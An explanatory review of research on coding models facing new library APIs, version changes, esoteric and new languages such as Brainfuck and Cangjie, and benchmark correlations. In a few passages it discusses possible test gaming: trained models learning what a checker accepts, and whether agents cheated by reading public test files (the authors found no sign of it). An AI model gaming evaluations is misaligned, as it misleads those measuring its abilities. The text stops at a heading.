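A library's API is its set of functions, with their names, inputs and outputs. A model may have seen a function despite its recent release, and may barely know an older function that few programs use. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore tested what each model knew. They took 21 Python libraries and, for nearly all of them, compared the latest release as of December 1, 2023 with the current one. They found 2,600 functions and classes that were new or took different inputs.

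GPT-5-mini then wrote tasks, each a short program with a gap for the function to fill. The task descriptions don't name the function. For example, one task requires a filter that removes high frequencies from audio, and the intended solution calls `kaiser_sinc_filter1d`, a recent addition to a library for generating images and audio. A task entered a model's set only if the model failed it three times without information about the function and GPT-5-mini solved it at least once in three attempts with full information. For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this left 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions.

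To pass, a program must run without errors and call the intended function in much the same way as the reference solution. The check doesn't compare the program's final output with the reference, so an incorrect program can pass. It also rejects programs that do the task another way. On 348 of the tasks, the model without documentation wrote its own version of the function 78% of the time, and some of those versions may have worked. Its near-zero score therefore shows that it didn't use the intended function, but doesn't tell us whether it could do the tasks.

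### Which information helps

Liu and colleagues varied what they put in the prompt. A signature here means the function's name plus its inputs, with their types, default values and meanings.

| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Name only | 20.4% |
| Signature | 43.0% |
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| The function's source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
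| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |

Adding the description to the signature raised the score from 43.0% to 46.9%. This is a better measure of the description's value than testing it alone, where it looks almost useless. The sample description in the paper never gives the function's name, and a program can't call a function without it.

Examples helped most, partly because the model could copy them. In 85% of tasks, the reference solution named the same inputs as one of the examples. When the researchers substituted examples that had not been used to write the tasks, that share fell to 68%. On the tasks they could compare, the score with examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0%. So some of the success came from completing patterns in the prompt rather than patterns from the training data.

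Examples are less reliable when an existing function has changed. One function in the set gained an option for choosing its output format, and an example that omits the option won't show how to use it. Adding signatures to the original examples raised the score for changed functions from 61.2% to 71.4%, but raised the score for new functions by less than one percentage point.

The researchers also sorted failures into six categories. The table gives the results for the 348 tasks, as percentages.

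| Outcome | What happened | No documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | The program passed | 0.3 | 71.3 |
| Selection error | The model used another function or its own code | 79.0 | 9.5 |
| Import error | It referred to the function but didn't load it properly | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| Syntax error | It wrote invalid Python | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Parameter error | It gave the function the wrong inputs | 4.6 | 3.4 |
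| Shape or type error | It gave the right inputs, but with data in the wrong form | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Logic error | It called the function acceptably but got the rest wrong | 1.7 | 10.6 |

The selection category covers both not knowing that a function exists and choosing the wrong one, so the labels alone don't distinguish these failures. The large drop once documentation was available suggests that most came from missing knowledge. Logic errors rose because many more programs got as far as calling the function. With full documentation, logic errors were the most common failure.

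### Two recent libraries

Most real programs need several functions from a library. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this case with two libraries that first appeared in June 2024: ndonnx, which builds machine-learning models from operations on arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on Nvidia's graphics chips. They chose these libraries because they were recent, useful, well documented and large enough for tasks that combine functions. Five experienced programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx, which need 4.6 functions on average, and 187 for numba-cuda, which need 6.7. Each task has about nine tests.

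The models may have seen more code like numba-cuda's in training than its release date suggests, because it took over the `numba.cuda` part of a much older library. When the small models had no documentation, 26% of their calls to ndonnx were to functions that don't exist, compared with 8% for numba-cuda.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the signature and description of every function that each task required, so the models no longer had to find the right documentation. On ndonnx, this raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt by 11 to 29 points, depending on the model. On numba-cuda, the gain was only 5 to 9 points. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, solved just 37.9% of the ndonnx tasks and 39.0% of the numba-cuda tasks.

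Missing information does not easily explain some of the failures. One small model passed only the condition to `where`, a function that chooses between two values according to a condition, even though the documentation in the model's prompt listed all three inputs.

The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is using the functions, rather than lack of access to their documentation. That is probably right for the mistake with `where`, but the documentation had no worked examples, which were the most useful information in NovelAPIBench. Occasional errors also add up, as they may have in ThonPy. If a model used each function correctly 87% of the time and its errors were independent, it would solve about 53% of tasks that need 4.6 functions, close to the 52.6% that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored on ndonnx with documentation.

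### Missing or badly retrieved documentation

In practice, a program often searches the documentation and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval. When Liu and colleagues replaced the intended function's full documentation with the top five search results, the score fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

| Search result | Tasks | Solved with full documentation | Solved with retrieved passages |
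|---|---|---|---|
| Included the intended function | 1,292 | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| Missed the intended function | 378 | 60.1% | 1.9% |

About 13 of the 20 lost points come from tasks where the search missed the function. The model solved most of those tasks when it had the right pages, so these failures provide almost no evidence about its ability to reason. The other seven points are harder to interpret, because the search may have found only part of the documentation, or passages about other functions may have distracted the model.

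Retrieval was far worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Three search methods found between 19% and 23% of the required functions for ndonnx and between 4% and 10% for numba-cuda. The simplest method lowered one model's ndonnx score from 20.4% to 15.0%. A low score with retrieval can therefore result from a bad search, so researchers should report how often the search found the functions the task required.

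### What training adds

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models on the new libraries with a method called PriCoder. Each model wrote simple exercises from the documentation, then combined them into more varied ones. The researchers kept only exercises whose solutions were valid Python, passed automatically generated tests and were accepted by a judge model. They then trained each model on its own exercises, about 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved in one attempt.

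| Library and model | Untrained | Untrained, with documentation | Trained | Trained, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| ndonnx, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| ndonnx, Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| numba-cuda, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| numba-cuda, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
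| numba-cuda, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

This experiment isolates the effect of familiarity unusually well because it added familiarity without changing the test tasks. Most tests in this area remove familiarity, which risks making the task harder. Scores without documentation rose by 14 to 28 points, while HumanEval scores stayed about the same or fell, so the gain did not simply come from better general programming ability. For small models at least, knowing a library can account for a large part of a coding score.

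Training can also make a model better at using documentation for functions that the training didn't cover. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks for 80% of the functions and tested it on the rest. They trained one version on solved tasks alone and another with documentation added to the training prompts, mixed with pages about irrelevant functions. With full documentation in the test, these versions solved 82.8% and 85.3% of the tasks, respectively, compared with 71.3% before training. Without documentation, neither solved more than 2.3%.

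Up to about half of that improvement may come from learning what the test accepts. The check rejects answers in which the model writes its own version of the function. Even with documentation, the untrained model did this in 24 of the 348 tasks, while each trained version did it only once. But the version trained with documentation solved 24 of the 37 tasks where the untrained model had made a logic error, so it probably got better at fitting functions into programs too.

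A model trained on a function may not be able to use it in new ways. In another experiment, a model trained for longer on some tasks for a set of functions solved 97.4% of those tasks, but only 19.5% of new tasks for the same functions without documentation. The untrained model solved 65.6% of the new tasks with documentation.

### When the familiar call is wrong

Libraries also change, so a call that was right in one version may be wrong in another. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 problems that each specify a library version. Most of these versions came out before the models' training data ended, so the models had probably seen the correct calls along with outdated ones.

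One problem asks for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with an input called `bw`, as in older versions, but the test requires the newer `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The largest models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Giving GPT-4.1 retrieved documentation raised its score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Showing it the error from a visible test and letting it try again raised the score to 63.4%. But an error message can reveal the answer, as in the seaborn problem, where it names both replacements.

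These scores barely correlated with the models' LiveCodeBench scores (r = 0.13) and correlated moderately with their SWE-bench scores (r = 0.68). Skill at contest problems may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a model can distinguish between library versions. But many of the scores were within a few points of each other, with standard errors of almost three points, so noise could hide a real relationship.

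Newer models do much better on a related test. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) compared functions that stayed the same across versions of three scientific libraries with functions that were added, removed or changed. The models had no tools and no time to reason.

| Model | Unchanged functions | Changing functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
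| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |

Describing the required function to the models raised their accuracy at completing calls by 10 to 20 points, but adding the version number did not raise it further. Cipollone and colleagues infer that the models lack separate knowledge of each version. When they let three models reason first, scores rose but the gap remained, as one would expect if the models were missing facts. The gap is only about six points for the best models, and may be partly because newer functions appear in fewer training examples.

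When the prompt describes a change to a library, models' tendency to write code for the old version explains only some of their failures. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mostly small models descriptions of 270 recent library changes and asked for code that used them. About 75% of the answers contained at least an attempt to use the update. Of the answers that didn't, 16.4% used the old function and 42.1% left out the required function.

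When the models did try, 42.6% of their answers ran successfully, and adding full documentation raised this to 66.4%. Asking the models to check and revise their code raised the success rate by another 11 points. They already had all the relevant information, so some of their earlier failures came from not using it carefully.

### Learning within a session

When a model reads the documentation for a new function and uses it correctly, it has learned something within that session. Its parameters haven't changed, so it will need the documentation again next time. Using the function correctly shows that the model can do more than recall functions from training, but copying an example with new numbers takes much less understanding than building a larger program around the function.

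NovelAPIBench provides some evidence of the difference. With full documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 86.0% of the easy tasks, where the missing code was typically three lines long, but only 44.4% of the hard ones, where it was typically 15. On tasks that the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of the model had all failed without documentation, they solved 71.6%, 85.0% and 85.4% with it, respectively. The larger two were probably better at applying what they read, since differences in what the models remembered about the functions can't easily explain the higher scores.

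Learning from a supplied text can be much harder than learning one function. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new knowledge from long documents and apply it, in programming and other fields. When the benchmark was released, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Success with a page of documentation therefore doesn't show that a model can learn from any text.

Recent agents seem to cope well with new libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write libraries from scratch, then asked three other agents to build programs with them. Those three agents also used established libraries, which they had probably seen in training. The agents passed 84% to 87% of the tests in every condition, even with no library, because every problem was solvable without one.

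A better measure is how simple the programs were, since a library should save its user work. On a scale where 100 matches an expert's solution, programs scored 61.5 with the established libraries and 62.7 with new ones written by Claude Fable 5.1. Familiarity with the established libraries gave these agents no visible advantage, whereas training on a library gave the small models 14 to 28 points. However, the new libraries copied the basic design of the established ones in 11 of the 15 cases, so they weren't entirely unfamiliar. The agents also often rewrote features the library already offered, despite instructions to read the documentation and keep their own code thin.

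## Unfamiliar programming languages

A new library adds functions to a familiar language. A more drastic test is to keep the problem but switch to an unfamiliar language. One group of researchers did this twice in 2026, using the same problems and some of the same models, and got nearly opposite results. In March no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the unfamiliar languages, but in June one of those models solved 99.7%.

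Both studies used esoteric languages, which are working programming languages that are deliberately strange and almost never used for real software. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) had already tested models on simple tasks such as printing and sorting in two of these languages, with the full rules in the prompt. Most esoteric languages look so odd that patterns learned from other languages are less likely to mislead a model than they are in the altered versions of Python, but it is hard to write any program in them at all.

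### Eighty problems in five strange languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems and sorted them into four levels of difficulty before testing any model. An easy problem might be to add two numbers, a medium one to compute a factorial, a hard one to count the primes up to a limit, and an extra-hard one to count the pairs in a list that are out of order. A program passed only if its output exactly matched the expected output on six tests.

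In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79. These scores are a better baseline than the one in an earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench*, whose abstract compared scores in esoteric languages with scores of 85% to 95% on other benchmarks. The table shows the best score by any of five models in each esoteric language. The third column gives the number of GitHub projects tagged with each language. Python has 684,596.

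| Language | How a program works | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change numbers on a long tape | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands sit on a grid, and execution can turn in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, and numbers are built out of functions | 25 | 1.2% |
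| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and the dialogue does the calculations | 11 | 2.5% |

The 11.2% is nine problems. Every problem that any model solved in an esoteric language was an easy one.

Sharma and Chopra prompted the models in five ways. The simplest gave the model documentation for the language and one chance to answer, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after an interpreter ran it. In the first of these, the model saw the interpreter's results directly. In the second, another model acted as a critic and explained the errors in words. In the third, the model wrote an informal plan and then translated it into the language, and a critic reviewed the failures. Direct feedback produced the 11.2%, and the critics did not measurably improve the results.

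The solved examples hardly helped either. Out of 2,000 combinations of model, language and problem, models solved 26 without the examples and 31 with them. Sharma and Chopra conclude that examples can't make up for the missing training data.

However, the examples were benchmark problems, and they were the same in every run. In Whitespace, they included the solution to adding two numbers. A model that only copied the examples should have scored 3 out of 80, or 3.75%, but the score was lower in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language. In those 20, either the model failed to reproduce programs it had been shown or something about the test prevented correct copies from passing, and neither would be a failure to work out an algorithm.

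GPT-5.4's errors differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its answers were valid programs, but 35% to 60% ran and gave the wrong output. It typically chose a suitable algorithm but translated it badly, for example by moving one cell too far along the tape. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its answers failed before they could run because they broke the language's basic rules.

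### Scarce data or difficult languages

Sharma and Chopra say the gap exists mainly because the models have seen very little code in these languages and AI companies have no commercial reason to train on more. They argue that difficulty alone does not push scores into single digits across a whole benchmark, pointing out that AI systems have won medals at mathematical olympiads and discovered new algorithms. Models also remain accurate in Rust, which is less common than Python.

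Those successes show that models can solve hard problems, but not that Brainfuck programs are easy to write. A Brainfuck program works on a tape, which is a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255. Its commands move along the tape, add or subtract 1 in the current cell, read or print one character, and repeat a loop until the current cell is zero.

Now suppose the program has to add 999 and 1. In Python, the addition itself is `a + b`. Here, the input arrives as separate characters, so the program has to recognize the digits, store them in separate cells because 999 doesn't fit in one, add them with carrying, and convert the result back into characters. It also has to handle negative numbers.

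Scarcer languages didn't consistently get lower scores either. Befunge-98 had the highest score, though it has fewer tagged projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace. Whitespace had the lowest, despite having eleven times as many tagged projects as Shakespeare. These comparisons don't support the scarcity explanation, but they don't refute it, because the tags are voluntary and give only a rough idea of what the models saw in training.

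Human scores would help, but Sharma and Chopra report none. One of them wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation given to the models, so it was enough for a person. But that person could run each program and fix it, which models answering in one attempt could not do. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving their explanation would take a controlled experiment, such as training models on different amounts of code in invented languages of equal complexity.

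### The same problems with tools

In the June study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the problems to six agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table shows the percentage of the 80 problems each agent solved, with its score on SWE-bench Verified for comparison.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
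|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, "xhigh". In March, its best results in these four languages added up to 16 of 320 problems solved. In June, it solved 319. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how the two studies ran the test.

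| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the language | Documentation with worked examples | Reference card with common patterns |
| Running programs | Never, or once per revision | Unlimited |
| Information about the six tests | None, or all the inputs and expected outputs | Pass or fail only |
| Graded attempts | One, or one per revision | Three |
| Other tools | None | Files, a command line and languages such as Python |
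| Between problems | The model starts afresh | The agent keeps its files |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |

The June agents knew less about the tests than the models that revised their answers in March, so knowing more about them can't be the reason. Extra attempts alone don't explain much either. When Sharma and Chopra let GPT-5.4 answer each Befunge-98 problem eight times, it solved only 8.8% of the problems at least once.

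The instructions may explain some of the difference. The March paper's sample program in Shakespeare contains the line "You are 72", which the June reference card lists as invalid, so the documentation or the interpreter may have changed between the studies.

The unlimited runs, general tools, saved files and extra room to write probably mattered more. An agent could test one small piece of a program at a time, find out what a command did, and reuse the piece in later problems.

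Cheating could also explain the results, since the hidden tests came from a dataset that was already public. However, the instructions prohibited agents from reading the test files, and the code that Sharma and colleagues published from the runs does arithmetic instead of printing stored answers. GPT-5.4 and the Claude models came out before the dataset or at about the same time, so they are unlikely to have trained on it.

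Scores in Whitespace rose the most, from 0% for every model to 100% for three of the six agents. In March, models were supposed to answer only with invisible characters, but they kept adding formatting marks and English text. Sharma and Chopra report that the interpreter rejected visible characters, although their description of the language says it ignores them. Most of those answers would have failed either way, because the spaces and line breaks in the English text would have counted as commands.

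Sharma and Chopra did check that the models' tokenizers could represent a correct program. But a model may know which commands it needs and still be unable to write them as a long run of blanks. With tools, it can give the commands names and have a script produce the blanks. Opus wrote an 84-line script of this kind before attempting its first Whitespace problem. (A web summary by Sharma and colleagues describes Whitespace as solved without a generator, which the paper's own appendix contradicts.)

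Apart from its invisible code, Whitespace is a fairly ordinary low-level language, with commands for reading numbers, doing arithmetic on them and jumping to another part of the program. In June it was the easiest of the four languages, with an average score of 84% across the six agents. Brainfuck was the hardest at 35%, despite having the most public code. The March score of 0% is therefore very weak evidence of whether models could reason about Whitespace, and the June ranking suggests that a language's design matters at least as much as how often models have seen it.

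### Programs that write programs

Opus's Whitespace script is an example of metaprogramming, which means writing a program whose output is another program. The strongest agents did this for Brainfuck and Befunge-98 too. Here is a small Python script that writes Brainfuck:

```python
cells = {"balance": 0, "amount": 1}
position = 0
code = ""

def go(name):
    global position, code
    steps = cells[name] - position
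    code += ">" * steps + "<" * -steps
    position = cells[name]

def subtract(a, b):
    global code
    go(b); code += "[-"
    go(a); code += "-"
    go(b); code += "]"

subtract("balance", "amount")
print(code)
```

It prints `>[-<->]`. The arrows are moves along the tape, and the square brackets mark the loop. If `balance` holds 100 and `amount` holds 30, the loop runs 30 times and subtracts 1 from both cells each time, which leaves `balance` at 70 and `amount` at 0.

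Seven characters are easy to write by hand. But if a longer program needed `amount` in cell 40, a programmer writing by hand would have to recount the arrows everywhere the program uses it. With the script, the programmer changes one number. The script also lets the programmer think in terms of `subtract` and `balance` while Python tracks the position on the tape.

The instructions had not suggested using a generator, and Opus turned to one after a program it wrote by hand failed. It had written its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, the longest of them 115 bytes. For the fourth problem, adding two numbers, its handwritten program was 1,884 bytes and failed the hidden tests. Opus then built a Python library that could reserve cells, copy values, handle conditionals and do arithmetic on decimal digits. The library produced a 24,500-byte program that passed, and Opus used it again for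 multiplication and later problems.

Even with 99.99% accuracy per character and independent errors, a model would get all 24,500 characters right only 9% of the time. A program this long could also use up much of the 32,000-token limit in the March study. A script can produce thousands of characters from a few lines, and when the agent fixes a bug in `subtract`, every subtraction in the program changes.

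Sharma and colleagues then barred the two strongest agents from using generators. In Brainfuck, the number of problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply.

| Conditions | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| March, one answer | 2 |
| March, with revisions | 5 |
| June, no generators | 29 |
| June, all tools | 79 |

About a third of the improvement since March remained when a ban on code generators forced GPT-5.4 to write Brainfuck itself. The loss of the generators may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the agents' command line. An agent could also have used the command line to check its expected answers in Python, count characters or run many tests at once. A cleaner experiment would block only generated code and leave those other uses in place.

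Python wasn't essential, and any of the general-purpose languages tested would do if the agent knew it well. Opus solved 63 problems when it had to write its generators in JavaScript and 55 when it had to write them in Rust. GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

### Advice compared with working code

Weaker agents may fail because they don't think of using a generator, or because they can't build one that works. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, based mainly on Opus's successful runs, to treat Python as a compiler (a program that translates one language into another) and to store large numbers as separate digits. In another condition, the agents also received working helper code, but no solutions to the problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

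| Language and agent | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Brainfuck, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Befunge-98, Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mini | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Befunge-98, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, while the code raised GPT-5.4 mini's Brainfuck score more than sixfold. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently combine reliable pieces of code into working programs, but struggled to write those pieces themselves. Haiku couldn't do much even when given the pieces. This resembles the results on new libraries, where usage examples helped a model far more than a description of how a function worked.

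The helper code for Brainfuck contained generator functions much like `go` and `subtract`, but the helper code for Befunge-98 contained only a Python simulator that the agents could use to test their programs. Ready-made generator code therefore can't explain why GPT-5.4 mini improved so much with the Befunge-98 helper code. That large gain is surprising because the agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. Perhaps the agent could modify the simulator to show what a program was doing internally, or use it to run many tests automatically.

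As the researchers raised the limit on local test runs from 3 to 30 per problem, Opus improved in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed near the bottom. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, so its advantage there didn't come from writing more.

### Agents that look alike on SWE-bench Verified

The six agents score within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their average scores in the esoteric languages differ by as much as 88.4 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar languages reveal differences in ability that mainstream benchmarks hide. Leaked answers may also have narrowed the range on SWE-bench Verified by raising weaker models' scores.

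The scores range widely partly because the esoteric problems depend on each other. Most Brainfuck problems that involve numbers need the same routines for reading, storing and printing them. An agent that builds those routines early can go on to solve dozens of problems, while one that doesn't will fail nearly all of them, so a modest difference in ability can produce a huge difference in score. Because so many problems share these routines, the 80 results are closer to the results of a few large tests than to those of 80 separate ones.

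The lowest-scoring agent may also be mislabeled. The paper lists the model behind "Kimi K2.5" as `kimi-k2-thinking`, the name of an earlier Kimi model, but the SWE-bench Verified score in the comparison belongs to K2.5. Without Kimi, scores on the esoteric languages still span 75 points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that agent.

The agents' scores also differ on a familiar benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which consists of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The six agents' scores span 33 points, and their ranking is the same as on the esoteric languages, except that two pairs of adjacent agents swap places. The esoteric test may therefore measure general skill at using tools as well as the ability to cope with an unfamiliar language.

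### A new problem or a familiar one

One of two plausible readings of the June results is that the agents solved a new problem. They had to learn how each language behaved, choose a way to represent numbers, and find bugs in programs thousands of characters long. They also adapted standard methods to the language. In a separate run under looser rules, Opus had to check whether one text was a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". The usual method is to write one text twice in a row and search for the other inside it. Opus considered this but noted that searching is hard in Brainfuck, so it decided to compare every possible rotation instead.

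The other reading is that the agents turned the task back into a familiar one. Compilers are standard software, Brainfuck generators are publicly available, and models have been trained on a great deal of code that writes other code. Once an agent has functions for storing, adding and comparing numbers, most of the remaining work is ordinary programming, which these models do very well. When generators were banned, both agents solved less than half as many problems, which fits this reading.

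I think both readings are right about different parts of the work. The agents relied heavily on familiar skills, but they had to recognize that those skills were relevant and build a reliable way to apply them in the new language. Written advice failed, which shows that building this was a substantial part of the difficulty. Human programmers likewise rarely write machine code, and nobody considers using a compiler a lack of reasoning.

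The June study therefore refutes the idea that the best models can program only in languages they have seen many examples of. It doesn't show whether they could do as well without a familiar language to work from. They scored low without generators, but writing long Brainfuck programs by hand would be hard for anyone.

A comparison with experienced programmers would help here too. If their scores also fell by more than half without generators, the fall would mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. Sharma and colleagues also suggest inventing a new language, which would rule out help from public Brainfuck code.

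### Languages that are new but not strange

Tests in Cangjie come closer to separating the effect of scarce public code from the effect of a strange language design. Huawei released this general-purpose programming language in June 2024, so there is little public code in it, but it was designed for real software. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 HumanEval problems into Cangjie and tested whether models could learn the language while solving them, without further training.

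The agent had up to 15 turns to browse and search the official documentation, look up data types, run pieces of code and submit solutions to visible tests. Its final score came from separate, private tests. The table compares the agent with models that had no help and models that could search the documentation up to five times but couldn't run code.

| Model | No help | Repeated searches | Agent |
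|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no prior knowledge of Cangjie, but it solved nearly half of the problems when given only a description of the language. In the March study, models given complete documentation for an esoteric language solved at most a few percent of the problems in one attempt. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that the strange designs of the esoteric languages account for much of the failure in the March study.

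Most of the remaining errors in Cangjie were in the language rather than the algorithm. With the agent's tools, 80.7% of Qwen3-Max's programs compiled, and about nine in ten of those also passed the private tests. The algorithms were probably familiar because HumanEval is old and widely copied, so this test isolates language learning fairly well.

Without the tools for running and submitting programs, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, about what it achieved by searching alone. The score fell just as far without the search tool, so the agent needed both the documentation and the chance to test what it had understood. Fixing existing programs was easier. Qwen3-Max repaired 62.5% of 32 faulty Cangjie programs without any help, presumably because it could see from each one what valid code looks like.

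Examples may also help a model more when the new language resembles a familiar one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) tested four languages, including Pyth and Minipy, both based on Python. Models first attempted some problems, people checked the solutions, and the correct ones became examples in later prompts. This raised DeepSeek's accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, and accuracy on HumanEval problems in Minipy rose from 51% to 65%.

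Sharma and Chopra argue that these examples worked, when their own did not, because the models could draw on what they knew about Python. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues also chose examples similar to the problems being tested, while Sharma and Chopra used the same three easy programs every time.

Among mainstream languages, unfamiliarity now seems to affect how many tokens agents use more than how often they succeed. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five models on 100 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, the least widely used of the four. Success rates were comparable, but after the researchers controlled for problem difficulty, agents used the fewest tokens in Python and significantly more in the other three, with the most in OCaml.

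In the less familiar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile. Sometimes they wrote a solution in Python first and then translated it, a milder version of what Opus did with Brainfuck. Some of the extra work may come from the languages themselves, since Java, Rust and OCaml all check data types before a program runs and reject errors that Python would let through. A benchmark that reports only the share of problems solved would not show this difference.

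## From coding scores to reasoning outside coding

A model that works out its solutions to coding problems without leaked answers or familiar templates might still be no better than other models at interpreting a contract or planning an experiment. Researchers can test whether coding ability carries over by checking whether the models that do best on coding benchmarks also do best on other benchmarks. They can also change how much code a model trains on and measure its reasoning on tasks outside coding.

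### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated the Spearman rank correlation between each pair of 15 benchmarks, which measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So models that rank high on coding benchmarks tend to rank high on other benchmarks too.

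Some of this agreement comes simply from comparing old models with new ones. Take six models, three from 2023 and three from 2026, and suppose the newer three beat the older three at both coding and law. Within each year, however, the best coder is the worst at law. From worst to best at coding, the models' ranks are 1 to 6, and their ranks at law are 3, 2, 1, 6, 5 and 4. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

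ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 96/210 ≈ 0.54

The correlation is fairly strong, yet the worst coder among the 2026 models is the best choice for legal work. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. METR's measure of task length, for example, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which earlier sections used to compare models, relies on this agreement to combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

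expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is its index score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the available results, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table shows the expected scores on two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

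| Model's index | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They accept that no single number can capture what a model can do, but the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

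A single coding benchmark can be a much worse guide than a combined measure. Ho and colleagues also tried to predict METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete. Their combined measure accounted for 85% of the variation, but SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average for every model. Few models had both scores, so this result could easily change with more data.

### General ability or investment in everything

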